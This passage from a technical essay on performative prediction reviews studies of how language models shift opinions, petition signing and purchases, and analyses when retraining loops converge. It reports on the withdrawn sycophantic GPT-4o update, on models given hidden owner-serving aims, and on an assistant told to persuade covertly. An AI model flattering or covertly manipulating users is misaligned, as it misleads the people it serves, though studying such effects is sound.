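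The 14-point difference has some bearing on ε, which compares one model with another, because the control group also talked to a language model, about a neutral topic. The difference therefore compares two ways of deploying such a system. If a developer might release either a version that argues for a policy or one that avoids politics, the choice can change average opinion by 14 points among people who have just talked to the model. The margin over the debaters has no bearing on ε because it doesn't compare two models.

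Effects look smaller when people ask for everyday advice. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o a practical question, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the model had a hidden aim that served its owner, such as encouraging emotional reliance or unnecessary spending, a hidden aim to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Belief in a related statement moved by 3.3 points out of 100 on average, and the median shift was near zero.

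That average is a poor guide to how far individuals moved, because the shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so many people moved a long way in one direction or the other. Part of this spread must be noise, since people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. But the harmful and benign aims would often push the same belief in opposite directions, so averaging over both can hide real movement. Shifts that cancel out within one version's audience add nothing to ε, but ε would capture the difference if one version pushed everybody up and the next pushed everybody down.

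Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to predict each participant's final belief from the transcript. A developer might hope to use such predictions to test unreleased models on a simulated public, since the bound on ε has to cover those models too. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The detailed results on the size of the shifts are mixed, although the paper's abstract says that models systematically underestimate how far people move. The actual mean shift was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 or less, Llama-3.1-70B 5.2 to 6.1, and Gemini-2.0-Flash 4.8 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V3.1's prediction was almost exactly right without personal details about the participants, but too low with them. A simulated public would thus put the average effect at anything from half to nearly twice its true size, depending on the model used.

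Existing detectors of manipulative language did no better. Of the scores that Shen and colleagues took from earlier work, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the shift (r = 0.14). Screening out versions whose language looks manipulative would therefore not reliably remove the ones that move people most, so a developer could not count on a smaller ε for the remaining versions.

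### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion in a survey does not by itself change any data outside the survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. The 14,779 British participants each talked for about seven minutes with a model that argued for one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

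The effects on other actions were smaller. Participants gave the petition's sponsor an extra 4.9% of a bonus payment. They also clicked slightly more often in a tedious task that raised money for the sponsor, but that effect was no longer statistically significant without one petition, on child poverty.

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (correlation 0.05). Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and signing rose mainly among people who already did. So there is no single "human response" to put into the two-factor formula for ε. An update that adds more facts to replies might change people's survey answers but not their actions, and a value of ε measured on survey data would not apply to data on actions, or vice versa.

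The experiments on expert persuaders ended with a test of charitable giving. After talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the model by 21.3%. Both figures are again levels, and the stakes were small.

### How much is left after some months

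How long an effect lasts matters because a developer retrains on data that she collects weeks or months after a release. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after one month. In the 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies, at a median of ten months after the conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

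For data that record current opinion, such as polls, a long gap between conversation and measurement thus shrinks the response by about six-sevenths. But a post written an hour after the conversation stays in the archive permanently, and the next training run can collect it even if the writer has since changed her mind. These figures also describe one conversation or a few, whereas many users return to an assistant daily. Whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it is still an open question, which the assumption of a fixed, memoryless response rules out.

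### Comparisons between versions

In the 2025 experiments, an ordinary product update increased the influence of OpenAI's GPT-4o on opinion by more than a third. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. The two were thought to be equal in scale but to differ in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text.

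Hackenburg and colleagues link the gain to how much information the replies contained. Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims per conversation, and the March version made more such claims. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower.

Instructions can affect how persuasive an assistant is far more than the choice of model does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a real book to receive, using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. When the search page listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When an assistant showed sponsored books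 first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which is not significantly more than with the search page. When the assistant had instructions to persuade, 61.2% did.

No two of the five models differed significantly when given the same instructions. A clear "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand lowered the persuasive assistant's success rate to 55.5%, which was not a significant change. The rate fell to 40.7% when the assistant was instructed to persuade without being noticed. A similar share of people in every condition (30% to 39%) kept their book when offered a dollar instead, so the assistant changed which book people chose without measurably changing how much they valued it.

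The neutral assistant shows that ranking changes don't always have large effects. Moving an item to the first position is a jump in the output, but people hardly responded to it. The persuasive assistant ran on the same weights as the neutral one, yet 34 more people in every hundred chose a sponsored book when using it. The distance between the two in weights is zero, so no finite ε allows for that difference. If θ stands for the weights alone, D(θ) is not well defined, because whoever writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) can change the data without changing θ, so the prompt has to count as part of the model.

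| What differed between versions | Outcome | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against August 2024 | Political opinion, 0–100 | 3.5 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Ten times the training computation (fitted trend) | Political opinion | 1.6 points | Same |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, open models | Political opinion | 2.3 points | Same |
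| The same selection of replies, commercial models | Political opinion | 0.6 points | Same |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues | Political opinion | 0.3 points, not significant | Same |
| Giving the model personal information | Political opinion | 0.4 points | Same |
| Prompt to supply facts against a basic prompt | Political opinion | 2.3 points | Same |
| Normal replies against replies of human length and speed | Political opinion | 4.2 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders |
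| Best against worst of eight persuasive prompts | Signing a petition | 7.5 percentage points | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
| Prompt to persuade against neutral description | Choosing a sponsored book | 34.4 percentage points | Salvi and colleagues |

Most of these differences between versions are much smaller than the effects of the versions themselves. All eight prompts in the petition experiment raised signing by at least 16 points, and the choice among them mattered by at most 7.5. The last row is an exception because it compares a version meant to persuade with one that was not. Personalisation, by any method, made a difference of at most one point in these tests. This is some evidence that giving each user a separate reply does not make ε much larger, at least for a single conversation with a stranger.

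### Turning one trait up and down

The comparisons so far are between separate versions, so they measure a difference in effect but have no natural unit for the change that produced it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring a slope in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They found a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B that makes its replies warmer and more personal, and added it to the activations, multiplied by a number λ. Replies were cold and formal at λ = −1, normal for the model at 0, and as relationship-seeking as the experiment allowed at +1. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ.

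The researchers then assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings of λ for a month of short conversations every weekday. On a scale of 0 to 100, users rated the versions with positive λ 7.4 points more engaging than those with negative λ. If the five settings were evenly spaced, the positive and negative settings were 1.5 apart on average, so engagement ratings rose by about 5 points per unit of λ. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, which was not significant, so their slope was close to zero.

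The theorem depends on the steepest slope, which the average understates. Engagement rose with λ up to a moderate setting and then fell, so the rise and fall partly cancel in the average. The slope also shrank with use. The gap between the warm and cold versions was 11 points in the first session and 4 by the twentieth, so on the same spacing the slope fell from about 7 points per unit of λ to under 3.

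These ratings are close to what a developer collects when training on user feedback, so the experiment measures the right kind of data for that loop. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same trait and found that the median 2025 model behaved like their steered model at λ = 0.28. One could therefore place two successive releases on the λ scale and read off the expected difference in ratings. This would give ε along one direction, but a language model can change in many others.

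### What these numbers do in a retraining loop

A small model shows how large effects of this size are for the theory. Suppose an assistant estimates the share p of the public that supports a policy, and argues for the policy in a share p of its conversations and against it in the rest. Let support be 60% without the assistant. Suppose everybody has one such conversation, which moves support 14 points towards the side the assistant took, and treat the opinion scale as if it measured support. The studies did not test both sides of one issue in this way, so the symmetry is an assumption. Then

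R(p) = 0.6 + 0.14p − 0.14(1 − p) = 0.46 + 0.28p.

The slope is 0.28, and under squared error the feedback strength ρ is also 0.28. Each round of retraining cuts the error to about a quarter of its previous value, and p settles at 0.46/0.72, or about 64%. The theorem's condition holds comfortably, but the loop still raises the majority from 60% to 64%. If the effect were only the 1.9 points that remained after ten months, the slope would be 0.04 and the assistant would settle at 60.4%.

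The slope is small because the assistant chooses its side at random, which makes the response a straight line. More generally, if no two transcripts would leave the average reader more than M points apart, then two versions whose transcripts have a total variation distance of t cannot produce average opinions more than Mt points apart. So when distance is measured on outputs, a limit on the level of influence also limits the slope. The comparison of the two GPT-4o versions gives a lower bound. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the response was at least 3.5 points per unit of distance.

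Now suppose the public is evenly split and the assistant always argues for the side it believes has the majority. Support becomes 36% if the estimate is below one half and 64% if it is above. The slope at one half is therefore infinite, and 36% and 64% are both self-consistent estimates. Which one the public ends up with depends on the first estimate. With the ten-month effect, the two outcomes are about 48% and 52%. In both cases people are as persuadable as before, so whether the theorem applies depends on the assistant's rule for turning an estimate into an argument. When the theorem doesn't apply, stronger persuasion puts the two possible outcomes further apart.

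All of this assumes that everyone has the conversation. The participants were volunteers paid to talk for several minutes about a subject the researchers had chosen. If only one user in twenty had such a conversation, an effect of 14 points would average 0.7 points across all users.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of sound advice. They validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on 24 April and was completed the next day. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour, and on 28 April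 it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. This is the right design for measuring how much a change in the model changes users' beliefs and actions. The test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

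OpenAI published no figures from the test. Its release process included no sycophancy evaluation, and it reported nothing about what users came to believe or what they did on the model's advice. For the loop that trains on user feedback, the company measured how the data changed between two versions, but outsiders know only the direction of the change. There is no such measurement for the loop that trains on what people later write. The three or four days of full release don't provide one, because everybody had the new version and there was no comparison group.

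Two details of OpenAI's account bear on whether testing could ever bound ε. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update, so its own sense of how much the model had changed was a poor guide to how differently it would behave. The update also combined several changes, to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately therefore does not bound their combined effect, which ε must also cover.

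### Measuring influence from outside the company

Outsiders can sometimes put a lower bound on a company's performative power P, the furthest it could move its users on average, even though they cannot run its A/B tests. They have to choose which users to count, which actions to consider and how to measure the distance users move. For a language model, the users might be people who ask about an election, the actions the system prompts that the operator could install, and the distance the change in a voter's support for a candidate. The size of one action's average effect is enough to give a lower bound, because movements in opposite directions cancel in that average, so it cannot exceed the average distance users move. If the actions include an instruction to persuade and the users are the people in the expert-persuader experiments, P is at least about 14 points immediately after the conversation.

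Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain how to estimate such a bound by causal inference, either from existing data or by experiment. In their web search example, Mendler-Dünner and co-authors built a browser extension that runs a randomised experiment on its users to estimate how a result's position affects whether people click it. If a search company can adjust its scores enough to swap two neighbouring results, its power is at least as large as this effect, provided that one user's treatment does not affect another's clicks.

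Because the extension sits between the company and the user, the experiment does not need the company's cooperation. The same design could be used for language models. With users' consent, an extension could randomly send each conversation to one of two versions of a model, or add one of two instructions to the prompt, and then record what the users choose, click or write over the following weeks. It could also store the replies, so that researchers could calculate the distance between the two versions' outputs. Dividing the difference in the users' data by that distance would give a lower bound on the human factor in ε for people in ordinary use. None of the experiments described above provides this bound or a value of ε for a deployed language model, since each reports only an effect in points.

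*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performative prediction and concludes that people who deploy models lack a straightforward way to assess how performative a given use is. It proposes a matrix for judging the strength of a model's influence against its impact. This judgement can help decide how much supervision a system needs, but it cannot establish whether ρ is below 1.

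The assumption that users do not affect one another is harder to defend for conversation than for clicks. People repeat what an assistant told them, so some of the comparison group hears it too, and the measured difference shrinks. Randomising whole towns or workplaces would reduce this problem but would require many more participants.

The effects of forecasts are even harder to measure. None of these experiments gave people a model's probability for an event that their own behaviour could then change. An extension could tell some depositors that their bank has a 5% chance of failing and others that it has a 10% chance, then compare how much they withdraw. But the bank fails or survives for all depositors at once, while both figures are circulating, so the experiment couldn't isolate either forecast's effect on whether the bank fails. To estimate the slope of R, researchers would have to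 vary the published forecast across many comparable events.

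## What fails when predictions strongly change outcomes

The convergence theorem covers only feedback strengths ρ below 1, and none of the experiments above gives a value of ρ for a deployed language model. If ρ is above 1, retraining may still settle. It may also end somewhere that depends on the first model, alternate between two models forever, or run off without limit. A single forecast is enough to show most of this. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p, observes how often the event then happens, announces that frequency in the next round, and so on. Let the response function be

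R(p) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(p − 0.5))).

R is an S-shaped curve. When k is positive, a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and a larger k makes the curve steeper. The curve is steepest at p = 0.5, where its slope is k/4. Under squared error, ρ is the largest absolute slope of R, so ρ = |k|/4. Whatever k is, announcing 50% gives the event a 50% chance, so 50% is always a stable forecast.

| Round | k = 2, from 90% | k = 8, from 51% | k = 8, from 49% | k = −8, from 51% |
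|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 57.9% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 52.3% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 77.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 50.6% | 89.9% | 10.1% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 9 | 50.1% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 97.9% |

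### Several stable forecasts

With k = 2, ρ is 0.5 and 50% is the only stable forecast. Each round at least halves the forecast's distance from 50%, as the theorem guarantees.

With k = 8, ρ is 2 and there are three stable forecasts, at about 2.1%, 50% and 97.9%. Retraining moves a forecast that starts below 50% towards 2.1%, and one that starts above 50% towards 97.9%. Two forecasters who use the same method on the same population, but start two percentage points apart on either side of 50%, therefore end up about 96 points apart. Both final forecasts are accurate, so, as with the two forecasts of a bank failure, accuracy cannot be used to decide which one the public should have had. A system that seeks a good score would still prefer some of the three forecasts to others.

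Retraining still converges quickly here, although ρ is twice the permitted value, because ρ depends only on the steepest part of R, which is around 50%. At 97.9%, the slope of R is only 0.17, so each round of retraining near that point cuts the error to about a sixth of its previous size.

In this family, the extra stable forecasts appear as soon as ρ exceeds 1, and they move apart quickly as ρ increases. At ρ = 1.1, the stable forecasts are 25%, 50% and 75%. At exactly ρ = 1, the only stable forecast is 50%, and retraining reaches it very slowly. A forecaster who starts at 90% needs about 3,700 rounds to come within one percentage point of it, compared with six rounds at ρ = 0.5.

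### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A negative k describes an event that people prevent when they expect it and allow when they don't, such as a shortage that shops prevent by stocking up after a warning. With k = −8, 50% is the only stable forecast, but retraining ends up alternating between 2.1% and 97.9%. Each forecast matches the event's probability in the previous round, but announcing it moves the probability to the other value, so the forecast is badly wrong. The expected squared error is 0.94 in every round, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who announced 50% and never retrained.

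Smaller steps fix this failure. If the forecaster moves only a third of the way from the old forecast to the observed frequency, the forecasts after 97.9% are 66.0%, 51.2% and 50.0%. Smaller steps don't fix the failure for k = 8, because they slow the movement away from 50% but do not reverse it. The starting point still determines where the forecasts end.

### No stable forecast, or nothing but stable forecasts

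As k falls towards minus infinity, the curve becomes a step. This is the extreme case mentioned earlier, which comes from Perdomo and colleagues: the event happens for certain when the forecast is below one half, and never otherwise. No forecast is stable, because anything below one half should have been 1 and anything else should have been 0. The gap R(p) − p, which passes through zero in the argument of 1954, here jumps over it. The performatively optimal forecast is one half, with an error of 0.25, but a developer who retrained after announcing it would abandon it at once. (A random choice between models can be stable even here, as Farina and Perdomo show.)

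A stable model can also fail to exist because the parameters have no limit. Suppose the model is a guess θ at a quantity whose value becomes 1 + θ once people have heard the guess. Then ρ is 1, the equation θ = 1 + θ has no solution, and successive models are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the developer caps θ at 100, the models climb to 100 and stay there, and 100 is then stable in the formal sense that no permitted model fits the resulting outcome better. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that a stable model exists for any finite ε, however large, when the permitted range is closed and bounded and the loss is convex and continuous. With such a range and loss, a stable model can fail to exist only if the response jumps.

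The opposite failure occurs when R(p) = p, so that the event always has the probability announced. Here ρ is also 1, but every forecast is stable. A forecaster can announce 3% or 80% and build a perfect record either way. That record contains no information about the world, since the outcomes depend only on the announcement. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives the same result for text, showing that a language model that learns only from an unlimited supply of its own output does not change.

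If the forecaster sees only 100 outcomes per round, chance alone moves a forecast of 50% by about five points, and nothing corrects the change. The forecast drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, and it stays there because those forecasts always come true. The probability that it ends at 100% equals the first forecast.

### Why a stable model can be hard to find

When the forecast is a single number, a stable one is easy to find even if retraining fails. If R is continuous, the forecaster can use bisection. She announces the midpoint p of the range, checks the sign of R(p) − p, and keeps the half in which the sign still changes from positive to negative. Ten announcements narrow the range around a stable forecast to about a thousandth of its original width, even if ρ is a million. Bisection doesn't work with many parameters, because their possible values have no single order from low to high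 that would let the forecaster rule out half of them at each step.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a cleverer method could always find a stable model when ρ exceeds 1. Their hard cases look simple. The model θ is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is half the squared distance between θ and the data point. The response is affine, meaning that each coordinate of the data is a weighted sum of the parameters plus a constant. Here γ = β = 1, so ρ equals ε. The method has to find only an approximately stable model, for which, to a first approximation, no permitted change would lower the loss on the model's own data by more than a tolerance τ.

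This problem is PPAD-complete even when ρ is at most 1 + τ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for a tolerance τ of 0.001. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. The standard illustration is a huge map of one-way roads, where each town has at most one road in and one road out. A traveller who starts in a town with no road in must eventually reach a town with no road out, but may pass through exponentially many towns first. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. A fast method for finding stable models would therefore also find Nash equilibria in general games. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and most researchers believe none exists, though this is unproven.

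The single forecast shows why hardness begins so close to 1. If we replace the response at k = 8 with the mixture 0.9p + 0.1R(p), which gives the forecast itself a weight of 0.9 and the S-shaped curve a weight of 0.1, the steepest slope falls from 2 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The stable forecasts are still 2.1%, 50% and 97.9%, because the mixture equals p wherever R(p) = p. Anagnostides and colleagues do the same in many dimensions. They take a problem already known to be hard and mix its response with one that simply copies the model, which brings ρ as close to 1 as they like without changing the solutions. But mixing also shrinks the gap between model and response, to a tenth of its size in the example above, so the developer must make the gap ten times smaller to get equally close to a solution. The value of ρ at which hardness begins therefore depends on τ.

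In the affine case, only the computation is hard. A developer who could measure average responses exactly would know the whole rule after d + 1 suitably chosen deployments. If the parameters had no limits, she could then usually find the stable model by solving d linear equations. The problem becomes hard because each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, so she must also work out which ones end up at 0, at 1 or in between. When the permitted range has another shape, such as a ball, the paper proves hardness only for exponentially small tolerances.

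A separate result applies when the developer does not know how the population responds to her model, and the response need not be affine. If she can learn about the population only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would return, the number of trials she needs grows exponentially with d in the worst case, even for a fixed tolerance and a ρ slightly above 1. This lower bound holds however much computing power she has, and it does not depend on any unproven assumption about PPAD.

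Just above 1 there is still a narrow band where fast methods exist. The table leaves out constant factors except in the last row.

| Feedback strength ρ | Finding a model that is stable within tolerance τ |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works; the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) |
| Up to about 1 + τ⁴ | A variant of the ellipsoid method takes time that grows only with the number of digits of accuracy |
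| Up to about 1 + τ | An algorithm published by Diakonikolas in 2025 takes time polynomial in 1/τ |
| From 1 + τ/0.0147 | PPAD-hard in the worst case |

The last two thresholds differ only by a constant factor, so better algorithms cannot widen the band much unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how to compute a single stable model from finite data at exactly ρ = 1, provided the permitted range is bounded. The method also helps just below 1, because the number of deployments it needs does not grow as ρ approaches 1.

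Finding the model with the lowest performative risk, instead of a stable one, can also be computationally hard. In strategic classification, where people change their features through effort or expense to obtain a favourable decision, earlier work showed that finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues add that it can be hard even to find a classifier that no change to a single label would improve. A developer can reach one by repeatedly making single-label changes that improve the classifier, but this may take exponentially many steps.

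### Prediction sets that no longer hold

A developer might accept an imperfect model if she could state how uncertain it is. Conformal prediction expresses that uncertainty as a set of possible answers for each new case. It scores how badly the model fits each held-out case and finds a cutoff that, say, 90% of the scores don't exceed. The set then includes every answer whose score is within the cutoff. If new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. Deploying a model that changes the data breaks that condition.

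Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for prediction sets that are valid on the data a stable model produces. They write L for sensitivity measured in total variation. For a yes-or-no event, total variation is the difference between two probabilities, so L is the steepest slope of R and equals ρ under squared error. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a fixed amount of data can both guarantee the stated coverage for every population and sometimes rule out an answer.

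The proof starts from the response R(p) = p, where the event's chance equals the forecast, and shifts it slightly in two populations. In the first, the chance is higher than the forecast by a small amount, such as 0.001, up to a ceiling of 99.9%. In the second, it is lower by the same amount, down to a floor of 0.1%. The two populations differ by at most 0.002 at any forecast, but the shifts accumulate over rounds of retraining, so the only stable forecast is 99.9% in the first and 0.1% in the second. A useful prediction set therefore has to contain only "yes" in the first population and only "no" in the second. However many observations a forecaster has, the shift can be too small for her to detect. If she cannot tell which population she faces, she must either risk giving the wrong set or include both answers.

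Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that when L is 1 or more, the remedy is to reduce L rather than collect more data. This is too strong for any single population. In their theorem, they fix the amount of data first and then choose the population, but a developer faces one population, whose nudge does not shrink as she gathers more data. Some populations with a large L also cause no trouble. For example, L is 2 when k = 8, but a forecaster who starts at 51% can retrain for ten rounds and then offer the set "yes", which will be correct about 98% of the time.

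Useful guarantees are possible when ρ is below 1, but they require more data. Suppose a forecast of p makes the event's chance a + Lp. The stable forecast is then a/(1 − L), so an error of one percentage point in estimating a shifts it by two points if L = 0.5 and by ten if L = 0.9. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − L)². Compared with a population that does not respond, that is 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. One of the paper's two algorithms achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for smooth and strongly convex losses with ρ below 1. The other makes weaker assumptions about the loss, but its bound grows as 1/(1 − L)³, so the factors are 8 and 1,000.

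These factors describe how the required sample size grows and are not exact multipliers. In the paper's simulations, the sample needed to keep the shortfall in coverage below two percentage points followed the fitted line 107/(1 − L)² + 97. That comes to about 200 observations at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7, or 6.3 times as many, whereas 1/(1 − L)² alone would give 11 times as many.

The threshold of 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. Stating forecasts in percentage points instead of fractions would divide L by 100 without changing the population or ρ. For text, where total variation and the Wasserstein distance can differ widely, L could be above 1 and ρ below 1, or the reverse. The paper recommends estimating L from pilot deployments before relying on prediction sets, but a pilot, like any comparison of deployed models, could not confirm that L is small enough.

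### Stable models with the highest risk

Retraining can converge to the worst available model even when ρ is below 1, as an earlier example showed. The same happens in the running example at k = 3, where ρ is 0.75. Retraining converges from any starting point to 50%, the only stable forecast, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Announcing 100% would make the event 82% likely and have an expected squared error of only 0.18. Every other forecast has a lower performative risk than a forecast of 50%.

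Writing u for p − 0.5, the performative risk under squared error is

PR = 0.25 + u² − 2u(R(p) − 0.5).

When the forecast is close to 50%, R(p) − 0.5 is about ρu, so the risk is about 0.25 + (1 − 2ρ)u². The stable forecast is therefore a local minimum of the risk if ρ is below one half and a local maximum if ρ is above one half. Miller and colleagues found the same threshold in the earlier example, where the stable model's performative risk can exceed the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount. With ρ at 0.75, the excess is 0.25 when θ ranges from −1 to 1, as in the version described earlier, and 25 when θ ranges from −10 to 10.

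"Worst" here means the highest loss for the developer. At k = 3, 50% is also the only forecast that is true once announced. A forecaster who announces 100% has a lower loss because her announcement pushes the event closer to certainty, but her forecast is off by 18 percentage points. A developer can therefore lower its loss by giving the public a less accurate forecast.

A developer can sometimes still find the lowest risk when sensitivity is large. Miller and colleagues show that the performative risk can be convex at any strength of feedback when the model only shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters. The earlier example with ε = 1.2 is such a case. Its performative risk is convex and lowest at −5, so a developer who minimized it directly would find the stable model that retraining cannot reach.

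### What worst-case results leave open for real populations

The convergence theorem holds for every population with ρ below 1, while the negative results for ρ above 1 concern only the worst case. The hardness result means that no fast method succeeds on all cases (if PPAD is as hard as researchers believe), and the bounds on trials and on coverage mean that every procedure fails on some population. None of these results shows how common such populations are. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model in strategic classification, and they suspect that it may be easier than in general. They prove hardness only for a variant in which the decision-maker also sets the penalties for changing one's features.

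In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo call the assumed limits on a model's influence "patently false in practice". They point to medicine, education and online search, where people act when a score crosses a cutoff. The rough estimate for Wisconsin's schools is evidence against their objection in cases where a varied population smooths out these jumps in behavior. The objection is strongest where one agency or one agent makes a single large decision.

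The running example also gives forecasts far more influence than the experiments on language models measured. At k = 8, the announcement can move the event's chance from 2% to 98%, whereas the assistant in the earlier example could move support only between 36% and 64%. If the event's chance were limited to that narrower range, it could still respond steeply enough to the forecast to produce several stable forecasts or a cycle, but these would all lie between 36% and 64%.

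Hardt studies populations whose response is strong but has a simple form. Suppose that the average time people spend watching a video is s + bf, where s depends on the video's quality and not on the model, and f is the platform's prediction, which determines how prominently it shows the video. Under squared error, retraining replaces f with s + bf. If b = 3, the predictions grow without bound. Adding a penalty of 5f² to the loss pulls them towards zero. Each round then replaces f with (s + 3f)/6, which halves the distance between f and s/3, so the predictions converge to s/3. Two videos with s equal to 1 and 2 minutes get predictions of 20 and 40 seconds, which puts them in the right order.

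The predicted watch times, however, are badly wrong, because people actually watch these videos for 2 and 4 minutes. Hardt says explicitly that only the ranking is preserved, so the result is more useful to a recommender system than to a forecaster of probabilities. Even the ranking depends on b being the same for every video. If prominence has a stronger effect on the weaker video, with b = 5, its predicted watch time rises to 1 minute and it ranks above the better one. Without the penalty, the only stable model predicts −s/2, which makes the watch times negative and reverses the ranking.

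If the response is exactly affine and does not drift, and averages are measured with little noise, a developer can calculate the stable model after two rounds of retraining, even when further rounds would move away from it. In the worked example with ε = 1.2, retraining produced the models 0, 1 and 2.2. The second change is 1.2 times the first, and this ratio is the strength of the feedback. The stable model is therefore 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5.

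Hardt's argument works for language models only if there is a supply of text that the model has not influenced, which excludes text that people wrote after reading the model's answers. If 1% of each round's training text comes from such a source and the rest from the latest model, the difference between the model and that source shrinks by 1% per round and halves in 69 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all earlier text, and a tenth of the new text in each round is uninfluenced, halving the remaining difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

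## The convexity assumption and neural networks

In the examples so far, the feedback strength ρ = εβ/γ rose above 1 because people responded strongly. It can also rise above 1 when people respond weakly, if the curvature γ is small enough. Strong convexity limits how far the best fit can move when the data change. There is no such limit when γ is zero, and a neural network's loss is not even convex in its weights.

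### Convexity without curvature

Perdomo and colleagues show that ordinary convexity is not enough to make repeated retraining converge. In their example, the loss is βyθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and every outcome y equals εθ, where β and ε are positive. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but has no curvature. If the developer deploys a positive θ, y is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is a millionth. The only stable model is θ = 0, and retraining reaches it only by starting there.

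In ordinary supervised learning, a loss without strong convexity may take longer to minimise, but the minimum is just as good. Here, the lack of strong convexity prevents retraining from converging. Every model's loss in this example lies between −βε and βε, so the alternating models are at most 2βε worse than the best fit to their own data, a small gap when the response is weak.

### Log loss in scores and in weights

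Language models train on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The network computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Log loss is convex in these scores but not strongly convex, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

Fixing one of the scores removes this direction, but the loss still flattens as the model becomes confident. With two possible tokens, the loss's curvature with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at p = 50%, about 0.01 at 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%, so it has no positive lower bound.

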